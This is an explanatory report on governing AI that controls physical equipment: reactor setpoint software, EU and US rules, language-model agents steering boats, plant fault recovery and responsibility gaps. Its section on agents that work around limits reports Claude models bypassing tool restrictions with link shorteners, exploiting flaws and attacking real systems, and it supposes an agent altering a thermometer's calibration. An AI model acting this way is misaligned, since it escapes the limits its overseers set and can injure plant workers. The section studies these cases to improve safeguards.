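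Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control, and know how many false alarms to expect for each real one. Suppose a monitor checks the reactor software every hour, wrongly finds a fault in 1% of checks, and catches 90% of real faults, of which there are four a year. It will raise about 88 false alarms a year and fewer than four true ones. For this reactor, 88 needless returns to 90 °C would reduce production slightly, and catching the real faults is worth that loss. If the fallback were an operator adjusting valves by hand after months without practice, the same threshold might do more harm than good.

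Some of the advice is easy to carry out. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, so that an investigator can tell whether a person or the software raised a setpoint. They also recommend contracts that let the plant, not the supplier, control when AI features are on.

The agencies are firmest about large language models, which can invent plausible but false information and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Software can't sensibly raise a setpoint to increase production without judging whether the cooling can cope on a hot afternoon. That judgement is a safety decision, even if raising the setpoint isn't obviously one.

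All of this advice is voluntary. The guidance's worked examples cover software that only recommends maintenance, so owners have to figure out for themselves how the advice applies to software that moves a valve.

### When is an optimiser a safety component?

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for industrial software apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Software can qualify as a safety component in the management of critical infrastructure, which means digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants are not on that list, but software used in one might be high-risk if it were used instead on a boiler that heats a town.

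Software can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under one of the EU's listed safety laws. One of these laws covers pressure equipment, and a large pressurised reactor will usually need such an assessment. Software supplied separately from the reactor, as an add-on or a remote service, can count as a safety component too.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Optimising performance is not by itself a safety function, so the reactor software is a safety component only if its failure would endanger people or property.

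The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a close parallel in software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently. It is meant to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could release carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. Software that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown is more clearly a safety component, because its purpose is protection.

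Whether the reactor software resembles the gas appliance depends on how far the trip is counted on to prevent accidents. Suppose it is as reliable as the single-valve trip on the gas vessel, which had to act once in ten years and would fail to prevent an accident about once in 2,300 years. If the software's mistakes push the reactor to its limit once a year, there would be an accident about once in 230 years, even though the trip is unchanged. The European Commission treats an increase in hazard as endangerment but excludes failures that are only a theoretical possibility. It gives no number to separate the two, but a tenfold increase ought to count as endangerment.

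Other examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* suggest the opposite. Software that forecasts demand to optimise an electricity grid is not high-risk, because the core safety functions are handled separately. An owner could make the same argument about the reactor and its trip, though a demand forecast affects equipment less directly than a setpoint does. The examples are also hard to reconcile. Software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions on matters such as shutdowns, but not if it finds them for an operator to check. The Commission intends to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

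The EU postponed these duties because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. Infrastructure systems already in use before the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A similar exemption covers products, including new units of a model that was on the market before the deadline. An owner who installs the reactor software in 2027 might therefore never have to meet these duties. The EU's explanation of the exemption does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a model retrained on two more years of data still has the same design.

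### What an operator must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The plant's owner must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

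Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve an action beforehand. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The reactor software could therefore keep its authority to raise the setpoint, as long as an operator could lower it again.

The stop button, or a similar procedure, must bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". If an operator stops the software while the setpoint is 92 °C, and the software only stops sending commands, the setpoint stays at 92 °C. On the hot afternoon, the reactor would keep heating up even with the AI off. The button should therefore also restore the base setpoint of 90 °C, and the owner should test whether that is enough when the cooling is at its limit.

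Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the software. This is a weak remedy, because knowing about the tendency doesn't tell an operator when the software is wrong. Showing a second thermometer's reading on the same screen would probably help more.

### Machines that move and machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. In a chemical plant, it is more relevant to stirrers, pumps and vehicles than to the reactor vessel.

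The rules require autonomous mobile machinery to travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. They also provide for a supervisor, who receives information and alerts from the machine. According to CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, the supervisor can stop the machine, restart it in autonomous mode or bring it to a safe position. These powers are much narrower than full remote driving, which makes sense for someone who may be far away. But the mines in Australia had trouble with restarting, so the supervisor's screen would need to show whether anyone is standing near the machine.

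The Regulation also requires the risk assessment for machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour to take account of how the machine will behave later. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, an outside body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning with self-evolving behaviour to ensure a safety function. This rule would not apply to the reactor optimiser, which has no safety function, but it might apply to a machine-learning system that stops the stirrer when it detects a hand in the hatch.

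Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour, so no one can be certain which components it covers. An engineer could reasonably take the term to mean software that keeps learning while in use. Intertek thinks it reaches much further than many technologists assume, and it could conceivably include a model that was trained once and never changes again. Suppliers need to know because the answer determines whether they can assess such a component themselves.

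A less noticed rule, among the ergonomic principles that Certifico reproduces, is that designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" by the operator. A design that relied on an operator checking 288 small setpoint changes a day to catch a bad one would fit poorly with that rule. An alarm that sounds when the reactor gets hotter than the model predicted would fit better.

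Under the July 2026 amendments, the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including human oversight, into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act will still apply directly to pressure equipment. Similar requirements could therefore apply to the software on a plant's reactor vessel and the software on its stirrer, but under different laws.

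### Learned software and the trip

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 makes it hard to use machine learning inside a trip. Under the standard, engineers should specify beforehand what a program must do and then show that it does so. A learned model's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so engineers can't trace them to a specification. The failure calculations used for trips don't help much either, because a model that misreads a rare situation may misread it every time, and two copies will probably misread it together. CISA and its partners also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that plants require.

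The ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, leaves more room for the idea. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The certification company Nemko stresses that the report's guidance is not mandatory.

The reactor has conventional protection around AI-controlled equipment. This is the easiest of these arrangements to justify, because engineers can assess the trip in the usual way. They still have to estimate how often the software's actions will make the trip necessary, and they have little basis for that estimate before the software has run.

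An owner might also want a learned model to detect a runaway reaction earlier than a thermometer can, which would put AI inside a safety function. The risk would be much lower if the model could only add shutdowns and the conventional trip at 100 °C stayed in place. The model might then shut the reactor down unnecessarily, but it could not prevent a necessary shutdown.

TS 22440, a successor to the technical report, keeps the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. Its first part is called "Requirements", so it should give assessors firmer criteria to test against. Work on it has been slow. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed only in April 2026.

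### Two degrees under each rule

| Rule | Force | Does it cover the reactor software? | What it would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' guidance, 2025 | Voluntary | Yes | Human in the loop where possible, threshold for return to ordinary control, separate log identity |
| AI Act, infrastructure list | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Not in a chemical plant | Nothing here, Article 14 oversight in a listed sector |
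| AI Act, product safety | Binding from 2 August 2028 | If failure is dangerous and the vessel needs outside assessment | Operator able to monitor, reverse and stop it safely |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027, AI requirements by August 2028 | Only where it affects machinery such as the stirrer | Assessment of later behaviour, outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
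| TR 5469 | Guidance | Yes | Conventional safety function that works without the AI |

None of these rules forbids the software from raising the setpoint without approval. Under both CISA's guidance and the AI Act, people should be able to intervene, and the plant should end up in a safe condition when the AI stops. CISA prefers that a person approve routine changes, while the Act requires only oversight. The Act's approach suits this reactor better. If the reactor takes 20 minutes to warm by 2 °C, an operator with a good alarm has time to reverse a bad change, and the trip protects the reactor if nobody does.

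The rules do not define "up to 2 °C". If the software may add 2 °C to the current setpoint each time, five increases take it from 90 to 100 °C, and the reactor trips. If the limit is instead 2 °C above a fixed base of 90 °C, the highest setpoint allowed is always 92 °C. The owner has to write down the base, and the ordinary controller should reject any setpoint more than 2 °C above it.

They also don't specify how long the increase may last. An hour at 92 °C may be harmless, but a month could wear out a catalyst or corrode a pipe. Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly an operator must be able to notice and reverse a bad change, and the MASS Code similarly leaves "ample time" undefined.

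The MASS Code reserves one decision, the voyage plan, for the master. None of the rules for plants reserves a process decision for the operators, so the owner has to choose which decisions to leave to them. Changing the base temperature is a good candidate because it happens rarely, it shifts every later limit, and the operators have plenty of time to think about it.

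## Should language-model agents operate physical equipment?

An owner could also let a *language-model agent* make some process decisions. Such an agent makes its decisions with a large language model, or with a vision-language model that also reads images, and can call tools or issue commands. CISA and its partners advise against using such models for safety decisions. The argument for using them is that they could handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

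Ordinary collision-avoidance software may steer a ship past a diver's flag at a distance of 20 metres and score the pass as safe. A model trained on text and pictures from the internet can connect the flag with a person in the water, although no engineer programmed it to.

The same model takes seconds to answer, which is too slow for controlling a rudder, and it may give different answers to the same image. Its limits are also hard to define. An engineer can test a radar in rain and record the limit, but nobody can list all the flags, signs and odd objects that a model will recognise. This makes it difficult to specify the operational design domain called for in the MASS Code.

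### A choice of fifteen paths

Christensen and colleagues built a system called Semantic Lookout for the time between an alarm and an operator taking over. It uses one forward-facing camera on a small boat.

The alarm comes first. A vision-language model describes the camera image in one sentence, and a second program turns the sentence into a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The system compares this list with those of 1,000 ordinary images:

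anomaly score = 1 − highest similarity to any ordinary image

A score above 0.2375 raises the alarm. In a small test, the alarm caught all 10 artificial hazards, such as a burning dock, and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. The system checks an image every second or two. At one image every two seconds, a 4% error rate would mean 72 false alarms an hour. Many would come in runs, because consecutive images look alike, but an operator with three ships could not cope with even a quarter of them.

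A conventional program then marks which parts of the image are water, tries short straight paths ahead of the boat, and discards any that come within 40 pixels of something that isn't water. It draws up to 15 of the remaining paths on the image and numbers them. The vision-language model has to reply with the number of one path, or with 0 to hold position, plus a few words of explanation for the operator. If the reply is late or badly formed, the boat holds position. Otherwise it follows the chosen path at one knot, without choosing again.

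The program checks the paths only for visible obstacles. It would approve a path straight over a diver, so the diver's safety still depends on the model. The menu limits the damage from a bad choice because the boat moves slowly, travels only a short distance and keeps its voyage plan.

The operator's joystick always wins in the end, though not at the first touch. The system blends the two commands:

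thrust = (1 − α) × software's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

While the operator pushes the stick, α rises steadily from 0 to 1. At the start, the software's command has full weight and the operator's has half. If the two push equally hard in opposite directions, the boat follows the software until α reaches one third. An operator can probably push harder than software that is moving the boat at one knot, so the delay may be slight, but a surveyor should measure it before accepting that override is "immediate".

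### Forty harbour scenes

The researchers tested 21 combinations of model and settings on 40 harbour images, ten for each of four hazards. The diver flags and people in the water were real, but an image-editing model added the fires and warning signs.

The models described the scenes well. Another language model graded their descriptions against answers written by people. The best model scored 0.87 out of 1 and took 30 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

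Choosing a path was harder. At least 11 people judged the options in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. The researchers asked each model three times and used the majority answer, or defaulted to holding position if there was none. GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting performed best and took about 16 seconds. The table compares it with two rules that ignore what the scene means.

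| Acceptable choices, out of 10 | GPT-5 (low) | Always hold position | Always go to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (edited image) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver flag | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Warning sign (edited image) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Total, out of 40 | 27 | 18 | 20 |

The model's lead over the starboard rule is seven scenes, which could be chance in a sample of 40. Choosing the best of 21 combinations on the same scenes used to measure it also inflates its score. The whole lead comes from the edited images, where the hazards were large and obvious. In the scenes with real flags and people, the starboard rule was acceptable 14 times out of 20 and the model 11. In the model's favour, people thought its choice was among the best available paths in 19 of the 40 scenes, compared with 5 for the starboard path.

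Models that gave good descriptions did not always make good choices. For every kind of hazard, GPT-4.1 made exactly as many acceptable choices as the rule of holding position, so it probably held position nearly every time. The wording of the instructions also affected the choices. When the researchers told GPT-5 to prefer a numbered path whenever one was clearly safe, its acceptable choices fell from 68% to 59%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but an owner who switches to one would still have to repeat the tests.

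The researchers also simulated where the boat would go in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the model's chosen path had taken it an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire, while keeping course took it 4.3 metres closer and going to starboard took it 2.9 metres closer. The model's results ranged from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres farther, so one scene accounted for more than half of the average gain.

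The system ran five times on a real five-metre boat approaching a diver flag. A person triggered the alarm by hand, so the runs did not test the alarm itself. The model took about 30 seconds to choose what to do, in which time a cargo ship at 12 knots would travel 185 metres. Each operator then took over and docked safely. Several operators could not tell whether the software was steering or only making a suggestion, a confusion similar to the one on the *John S. McCain*.

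The models ran on their suppliers' servers, so an uncrewed ship that lost its link would be cut off from both the model and its operator, and could only hold position. Christensen and colleagues suggest trying smaller models that can run on board.

### Faults in a simulated plant

When a plant fault falls outside the rules engineers wrote beforehand, operators work out a recovery from alarms, procedures, diagrams and trends, and try to avoid a shutdown. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, have a language model plan the recovery, but an external checker reviews every proposal before it reaches the equipment. *From Detection to Action* (2026) also has agents validate their plans before carrying them out, and examines whether they can find a remedy in a reasonable time.

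*OperAItor* (2026) provides a simulated plant for testing language-model agents. The plant makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour and has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of working and standby pumps, and 11 independent safety functions. Without an agent, 18 fault scenarios end in a plant stop, at an assumed total cost of $399,000, or about $22,000 each. An agent that prevented all these stops would save roughly $399,000 at most. An explosion would cost far more, so an agent is worth having here only if it leaves the safety functions alone.

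The framework compares five ways of checking an agent's actions:

| Check before an action | Likely weakness |
|---|---|
| None | Every mistake reaches the plant |
| A second language model judges it | The judge may share the first model's error |
| A simulation of the plant tries it out | Takes time, and misses whatever the simulation leaves out |
| Fixed rules decide whether it is allowed | An allowed action can still be wrong at that moment |
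| Fixed rules plus a forecast of its effects | The forecast can be wrong |

An agent's actions need to be checked even when its diagnosis is right. Suppose an agent correctly finds that a pump is failing and switches to the standby. If it stops the first pump before the second is up to speed, the flow drops below a trip limit and the plant shuts down anyway. Checking only whether the agent is allowed to switch pumps would not prevent this, but a forecast of the flow should reveal the problem in advance.

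A fixed format for commands is a weaker protection, because it blocks garbled commands but would still allow a correctly formatted command to open the wrong valve. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents control a modular production system by sending commands that must fit a template. Extra training on examples made the commands correct more often.

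### Rebooting a plant under attack

*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, September 2026) describes an agent that decides whether to reboot a live industrial process during a network intrusion. The article is based on research in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026). The agent uses reinforcement learning, not a language model, but it shows what limiting an agent to a short list of actions does and doesn't solve.

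The agent defends a replica of a small plant network that contains three supervisory computers and the controllers of two water tanks. It cannot detect the intruder directly. Every 30 seconds it gets six counts of data packets: one for traffic between parts of the network, one for each computer and one for each tank's controller. From these it estimates how far the intruder has got. It then does nothing, resets one of the three computers, resets one of the two tank processes, or resets everything.

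The researchers set the price of each outcome in points. Resetting a computer costs 2 and resetting a tank process costs 3, so resetting everything costs 12. A tank under the intruder's control costs 10 for every 30 seconds it stays that way. If p is the probability that the intruder has the tank and n is the number of further periods the intruder would keep it, a reset is worthwhile when

p × 10 × n > 3

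For one period, the agent should reset if p is above 30%. For ten periods, or five minutes, it should reset if p is above 3%, so nearly all its resets would be false alarms.

The model applies the same 3-point penalty to a reset whatever the process is doing, and treats the reset as instantaneous. That may be fine for a water tank, but for a reactor that needs constant cooling, a badly timed reset could warrant a far larger penalty. At 60 points, the threshold over five minutes rises to 60%. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational safety, and plan to add safety constraints when they test the method on an industrial testbed.

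In 20 trials against each of three styles of attack, the best version of the agent performed nearly as well as one that could observe everything. But the agent's estimates rely on a model of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec points out, and a real intruder may behave differently.

In *BlueSTAR* (2026), fixed rules act first, and a language model receives their decisions and may only add to them. One rule closes any circuit breaker it finds open, because the paper treats an open breaker as an unambiguous sign of attack. That may be true in an exercise, but on a working grid a breaker may be open because someone is repairing the line, and closing it could kill them. A fixed rule makes the action predictable, but it still needs the information a person would check before restarting anything.

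### Agents that work around limits

Language-model agents can also reach their goals in ways that their limits were supposed to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It has since cut off live web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

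More serious cases came from cybersecurity exercises in which models were told to break into systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still continued the attack, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of harm. Anthropic stresses that the models kept to their assigned task, and considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

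The UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected the same model to the internet. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The rate of 9 in 43 is not a reliable estimate of what to expect in a plant, because it comes from hacking tests with the usual cyber safeguards off, and a plant agent has no instruction to attack anything. Commands to physical equipment can also fail in ways that commands to a website don't. *PLCBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can cause lasting physical effects through industrial controllers, notes that a valid command may be irrelevant to the process, or that the control logic may overwrite it. For example, an agent may open a valve and the ordinary controller may close it a second later.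 If neither the agent nor the controller keeps the process within safe limits, a trip is there to shut it down automatically.

The link-shortening cases apply more directly to physical equipment. The fetch tool restricted one route, and the agent found another to the same result. In the reactor whose software may raise the setpoint by no more than 2 °C, an agent that can also edit the thermometer's calibration could make it read three degrees low. The ordinary controller would then heat the reactor by three degrees, although the setpoint had not changed and no limit had formally been broken. This could happen without any intent to deceive if the agent had a production target and someone forgot to remove its access to the calibration tool. The owner should therefore check everything the agent can write to and use an independent thermometer to enforce the limit.

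The same configuration error could also happen at a plant. Engineers will test plant agents on simulations, and one wrong network address could send a test command to a real valve. Telling the agent that it is in a simulation makes this worse, because it gives the agent a reason to treat the consequences as unreal. A test network needs to be physically isolated from the plant.

Mistakes are harder to undo in a plant than on a website, where the owner can delete a false form. In either setting, anyone who hijacks an agent gains all the authority it holds.

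### Free command, a menu or advice

| | Free command | Vetted menu | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Send any command its tools accept | Pick one approved action | Suggest an action to a person |
| A situation nobody foresaw | It may find a new remedy | It fails if the remedy isn't listed | It may suggest a new remedy |
| Delay | The model's | The model's | The model's plus the person's |
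| Typical failure | A harmful command nobody thought to block | A permitted action at the wrong time, or too often | Wrong advice that sounds right |

Giving language models free command of equipment makes the most of what they add, but it is the hardest option to defend. Runtime assurance would enforce only the limits that somebody wrote down, and those limits are least likely to be complete in the unforeseen situations the model is meant to handle.

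Advice is probably the safest role for a model when decisions are slow. In the harbour scenes, however, models that missed the hazard sometimes still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, which is sensible on almost any water. An operator reading that advice could not tell that the model had mistaken a diver's flag for a buoy. It would help to mark the model's identifications on the camera image so that the operator can check them at a glance. Advice is also no use in the minutes before anyone is ready to take over.

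A menu is most useful during that interval. Engineers can test 16 actions one by one, which they could never do with every possible command. They also need to consider sequences, because seven actions with a choice every 30 seconds allow more than 280 million sequences in five minutes, including one that reboots the same tank ten times. Semantic Lookout avoids this problem by allowing one choice per alarm. A plant could also limit repeats and reserve the most drastic action, such as resetting everything, for a person.

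A sensible menu of actions for the reactor might let the agent restore the base setpoint, cut the feed by a tenth at most once an hour, or call an operator. Engineers would have to confirm that the reactor can tolerate each action in any state where the agent might choose it. Restarting a stopped pump should stay off the menu because the pump may be down for maintenance, as one was when workers restarted it on Piper Alpha.

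## Who is responsible for an action that no person approved?

Suppose the reactor's agent picks an action from its menu and cuts the feed by a tenth. The mixture thickens and blocks a pipe, and hot liquid burns the fitter who comes to clear it. The operator did not approve the cut and learned of it afterwards. The engineers who wrote the menu had tested that action, but never with this mixture. The company that trained the model had never seen the plant. None of them chose the action or expected the result.

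### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines disrupt the usual way of holding people responsible. People normally blame the operator if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. This is fair because responsibility depends on control, and the manual gives the operator control by describing what the machine will do. But no manual can describe what a machine will do after it has learned something new.

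In one of his examples, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, having learned from its own camera images which terrain is easy to cross, and drives into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars.

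Matthias argues that having a person check every decision would not help. A person can't check the decisions of a machine that has better information or acts too fast, and the machine would be unnecessary if an expert were always available.

Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, because their makers have to allow some mistakes. It is weaker for a controller that engineers train on a simulator, test and then leave unchanged. The engineers can't predict each action, but they can measure how often the controller goes wrong, and somebody decides that the rate is low enough. Matthias rightly replies that statistics can't rule out an error in a particular case. But a drug company can't predict which patient will react badly either, and it still has to answer for its tests and warnings.

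*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four kinds of responsibility gap, taken from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the action to those it affected, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. The last is the most useful to work on because a plant can close it before anyone gets hurt. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that none of the proposed solutions to the moral problem has won general agreement.

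### Control without approval

The best-known proposal is *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments wanted people to keep such control but had no detailed account of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) provided one, based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of ordinary human actions. That theory holds people responsible if their way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help a stranger fails the first test, and a victim of brainwashing fails the second. The paper treats a machine as part of the way people decide, which gives two conditions for meaningful human control.

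*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A good record is not enough to establish this, because tracking also depends on what the system would do if things were different. One image classifier, for example, seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was detecting the snow that appeared in most of the wolf pictures and would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

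*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Nobody meets this condition if programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The trip on the gas vessel closes the inlet only when the pressure is dangerous, as its engineer intended. If that engineer understood the valve and accepted responsibility for the limit, the trip can meet both conditions even though nobody approves the closure at the time. A system whose operator approves every request out of habit can fail both. The operator would have approved dangerous requests too, so the approvals don't track danger, and the operator may not know what the software can't detect.

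A trip can also pass in one place and fail in another. The oil-pressure trips on the *Viking Sky* tracked the need to protect the engines, which may be the only relevant reason far out at sea, but they could not respond to the rocks near the coast. A designer can deal with this by changing the machine or its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't cope with cyclists, much as mines keep out vehicles that aren't being tracked.

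Their account also removes an apparent contradiction in the MASS Code. Working from a draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) asks in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* how a function can be autonomous if the Code also requires human oversight. Autonomy and oversight are compatible if control does not require a person to take part in each action.

Meaningful control does not make an action right, however. A shipowner who knows that the software misses small boats, and sends the ship through a fishing ground anyway to save time, may well meet both conditions for control, and is to blame.

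### Four properties to check

Tracking and tracing are too abstract for an engineer to build to. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned them into four properties:

1. The system has an explicit domain that covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. Software may be able to pass 20 metres from a diver's flag, but it should keep much farther away.
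2. People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits. The crew of the *John S. McCain* lacked an accurate picture when they lost track of which station was steering.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Whoever makes a morally important decision knows at the time that they are responsible for it, and others can later trace the outcome back to that decision.

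The third property amounts to

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A master with the right to override but only 28 seconds to understand the situation has more authority than ability. Holding that master fully responsible for the result would break the rule.

The fourth requires records of human decisions in design, use and policy, which makes it stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. The 30 days of data that IMO asks ships to keep would show which turn the software made, but not why an engineer, three years earlier, chose a penalty of 15 points for a small turn.

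The first property is the hardest to enforce. Moral limits are difficult to express in numbers and people disagree about them, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundaries of the domain to remain unclear. They want people, not software, to decide when a system should go beyond those boundaries.

### A ship aground

Suppose a master commands four crewless cargo ships from an office, with alerts as frequent and as slow to resolve as in the earlier example of one operator and three ships. One night, while the master is busy with the other three, the fourth ship turns to avoid a fishing boat. The turn is within the limits the master approved, but it takes the ship towards a sandbank that has shifted since the last survey. The echo sounder detects the shallower water and raises an alert nine minutes before the ship runs aground, but the navigation software uses charted depths instead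 of the sounder's readings. The master doesn't open the alert until after the ship has run aground.

When a master oversees four ships, an alert waits 12 minutes on average, and the master may need another four minutes to take over. The ship had only nine minutes in total. With three ships, the wait and the takeover together would have averaged just under nine minutes. The owner's decision, months earlier, to assign the master a fourth ship mattered more than an extra hour of effort by the master would have that night.

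The ship fails the tracking condition because the software would have steered the same course whatever depth the sounder showed. An engineer could have discovered this in a simulator by changing only the measured depth.

Whether the ship meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. Suppose the supplier's engineers knew the software ignored the sounder, but assumed the master would watch the depth. The master accepted responsibility for the ship, but believed the software used every sensor. Nobody both understood the software and accepted responsibility for the ship, so there is a responsibility gap even though the ship had a named master throughout.

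| Who | What they decided | How they could have prevented the grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Master | To take command of four ships | By refusing the fourth, if the owner allowed it |
| Owner | To give one master four ships | By assigning two or three |
| Supplier | To leave the sounder out of the choice of course | By using it, or clearly warning the master |
| Flag administration | To accept the risk assessment | By asking what the ship does if nobody answers an alert |

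Slightly different facts would change the verdict. If the supplier had explained the limit in training, and the master had seen the alert at once and ignored it, the master would deserve much of the blame. The software would still have failed to track the depth, and the ship would still have been safer if it had stopped by itself after two minutes without an answer.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way for people to take responsibility for systems that are too fast, too slow or too numerous to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can set out in advance how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. A commander would work with a system in trials and simulations, slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and then authorise its future actions in an *advance control directive*. Devitt writes about weapons, and leaves open whether autonomous systems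 are predictable enough for this. A voyage plan is already a simple directive of this kind. The master would have learned more about the fourth ship from a day in a simulator with four ships and one unanswered alert than from reading its plan.

### Whose reasons, and how to measure them

Critics call meaningful human control ill-defined, and it is certainly hard to measure. Researchers have started trying to measure it in cars. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) uses behavioural measurements and questionnaires to compare cars in which the driver and the automation steer together with cars in which they take turns. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software that writes programs, describes a study that tested both conditions in interviews with 103 Tesla users. It suggests asking everyone involved in a system when they believe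 human approval is required, and treating inconsistent answers as evidence of a problem. If the supplier and the master had each been asked who was watching the depth, their answers would have revealed the gap in minutes.

Interviews are a good test of tracing but a poor test of tracking, because people can feel in control when they aren't. For 33 hours, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* saw no reason to take over. Changing one fact at a time in a simulator is a better test of tracking, although somebody still has to decide which facts to change and how many failures to accept.

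Deciding which reasons are relevant is harder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and say that which people and reasons count depends on context and social norms. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can respond perfectly to immediate reasons and still fail to respond to more distant ones. The ship did this when it turned to avoid the fishing boat and ran onto the sand. The paper also discusses the argument that a system should track the reasons that ought to count, which may differ from those that motivate the person in charge. An owner may care mostly about arriving on time, but that doesn't justify putting a fishing crew at risk.

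The law settles part of this dispute. For example, an automated car should follow the public traffic rules rather than one driver's interpretation of them, and COLREG, the international collision regulations, plays a similar role at sea. The law does not specify how much delay is acceptable to reduce the risk to a small boat by a given amount. Masters of crewed ships have always made that trade-off without stating it, but an engineer designing an automated ship has to express it as a number.

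### The moral crumple zone

A company could try to satisfy the tracing condition on paper by naming whoever sits closest to the controls. That operator may then take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) names this pattern after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

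One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed mainly human error in a front-page headline. Yet the managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

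In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software drove. The safety driver, who had been looking down, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

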